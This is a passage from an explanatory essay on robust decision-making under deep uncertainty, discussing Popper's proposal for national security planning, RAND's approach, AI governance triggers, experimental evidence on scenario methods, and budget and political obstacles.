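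Smith and colleagues plan to give future participants some of what earlier ones asked for, such as a way to identify the attacker quickly, and see whether it helps. This would be closer to the step in RDM where analysts revise a plan and test it again. Analysts could also go straight from an exercise to a simulation. To follow up the worry about telephones, for example, they could test how each response plan performs when communications fail for an hour, a day or a month.

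### Popper's proposal for national security

Popper wants to make this kind of testing a normal part of American national security policy. He lists six problems with the present process. One of them, the reluctance to reopen approved military scenarios, came up earlier. The other five are:

- Officials separate short-term operations from long-term aims. In Iraq, the United States won the military campaign without giving enough thought to what would follow.
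- Doubts disappear as reports move up the hierarchy. Junior staff know how weak a piece of intelligence is, but leaders see only the summary.
- Agencies keep information and responsibilities to themselves.
- Successful teams become overconfident and discourage late objections. Japanese officials called this "victory disease" after their early victories in the Second World War.
- Offices that study the long-term future lose support because busy colleagues don't see how they help.

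Popper's alternative follows the steps of an RDM analysis, except that officials would also list early warning signs of each plan's failure. The analysis would produce a chart of each plan's regret as the odds of a dangerous scenario rise. In Popper's example, one plan is rarely the best but is second best at most points on the chart, so it might suit officials who can't agree on the odds. They could also look up individual simulated cases to recover some of the detail that summaries leave out.

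Intelligence agencies would also shift from mainly predicting what will happen to studying which developments could prevent a policy from working, how vulnerable the current policy is to them, and how officials could make it less so. Popper insists that this would not amount to policy advice. But the two could be hard to keep separate, because an agency that points out the weaknesses of a minister's favourite plan is already close to joining the political argument about it.

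The American national security system had no complete process of this kind when Popper wrote in 2022. He could show that people had used each part, but not that the whole process would work.

Matheny, the head of RAND, told Schneider and Hauser that he saw RAND's work on deep uncertainty as continuing a Cold War tradition of inventing methods for decisions with very high stakes. He still valued tools that collect people's judgements, including prediction markets and the Delphi method, a way of gathering expert estimates that is designed to limit groupthink. RAND therefore uses deep uncertainty methods to supplement forecasting.

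Matheny also warned that people underestimate how bureaucracies distort decisions. Soviet laboratories developed some of their worst pathogens because the work brought prestige and promotions, not because any strategy required them. An agency could similarly favour whichever AI defence brings it the most staff, even if the analysis recommends a different one.

Researchers are beginning to propose similar ideas for AI policy in general. In *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, Xavier (2026) proposes rules that would remain usable whether AI progress slows, continues at its current rate or accelerates, with "if-then" triggers for stricter controls and reviews every three or six months. Xavier relies partly on scenarios from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, which considers the evidence too weak to rule out any of these paths. An RDM study would use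 far more than three paths, and Xavier did not test the framework.

### Whether the methods improve decisions

Governments can't easily tell from outcomes whether a planning method works. A good decision can turn out badly, and governments rarely face the same decision twice. If a better method raised the share of decisions that turn out well from 50% to 60%, a standard statistical test would need nearly 400 decisions made with each method to detect the difference reliably. No government makes that many comparable decisions about rivers, let alone about AI catastrophes.

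RDM's developers therefore tend to judge a decision by how people reached it. They want people to state their goals, use the best evidence, weigh trade-offs and consider many points of view. These criteria are reasonable, but RDM is designed to meet them, so it will usually score well. The developers have also called for more extensive evaluation of RDM's effects.

In an experiment reported in *Testing the scenario hypothesis*, Gong, Lempert and colleagues (2017) asked participants to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. Some received a set of scenarios describing the uncertainty, and others received a probabilistic forecast. Those given scenarios were more likely to choose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst ones.

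This shows that the presentation can change the choice, but not that it leads to a better one. In the invented loss table, a planner who knew that threat A had a 90% chance should buy the defence tailored to A. Scenarios that drew attention to B and C might push that planner towards the broad defence, which would be worse. The same scenarios would be more helpful to a planner whose 90% was only a guess.

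The choice of method may matter less than the decision to use one. Hall, Lempert and colleagues (2012), in *Robust Climate Policies Under Uncertainty*, applied RDM and info-gap analysis to greenhouse gas emissions and got similar but not identical recommendations. Recommendations from other methods can differ more. *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment Models* (2025), a review of climate economics, describes the worst-case rule as often too conservative and finds that no method for deep uncertainty gives policymakers a single answer.

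*Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025) observes that climate modellers often analyse uncertainty but rarely use the results to design robust policies. They mostly vary a model's inputs rather than question its structure. For AI threats, that would mean trying many values for the damage from cyberattacks while assuming that attackers never change targets.

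### One number, missing models and short budgets

Legislators often need a single figure, as the terrorism insurance debate showed, because they can't write "it depends on the ratio of small attacks to large ones" into a budget. Analysts can give them the expected cost along with the condition that would reverse the advice, so that legislators have a number to use and know which assumption to question.

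The lack of good models is a bigger obstacle for AI. Popper answers that officials already use unwritten models when they argue about what a rival will do. Analysts could interview experts, write down what each believes causes what, and test the plans against every version. This could work for a question such as how a rival would react to a new AI defence. But writing down a mistake that all the experts share doesn't correct it, so the analysts would still need a red team to challenge the shared assumptions.

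A full analysis also takes money and skilled staff, although cheap computing has made the simulations much less of a problem. A small agency could start by listing the assumptions behind its current plan, which requires no simulation.

Short political cycles are harder to deal with. Congress first created the terrorism insurance programme for three years, then extended it by two years and later by seven. Supporters thought the early periods were too short for a private market to develop. An expiry date forces legislators to review the programme, but unlike a trigger based on evidence, it arrives whether or not anything has changed.

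Popper found that long-term planning offices survive when their colleagues want their work. An office preparing for AI threats could earn that support by helping with this year's purchases, for example by finding the assumption most likely to make a new contract useless if it proves wrong. Its longer studies would then be ready when a crisis made money available. The European officials in Shamir and colleagues' exercises also hoped to use crises in this way.
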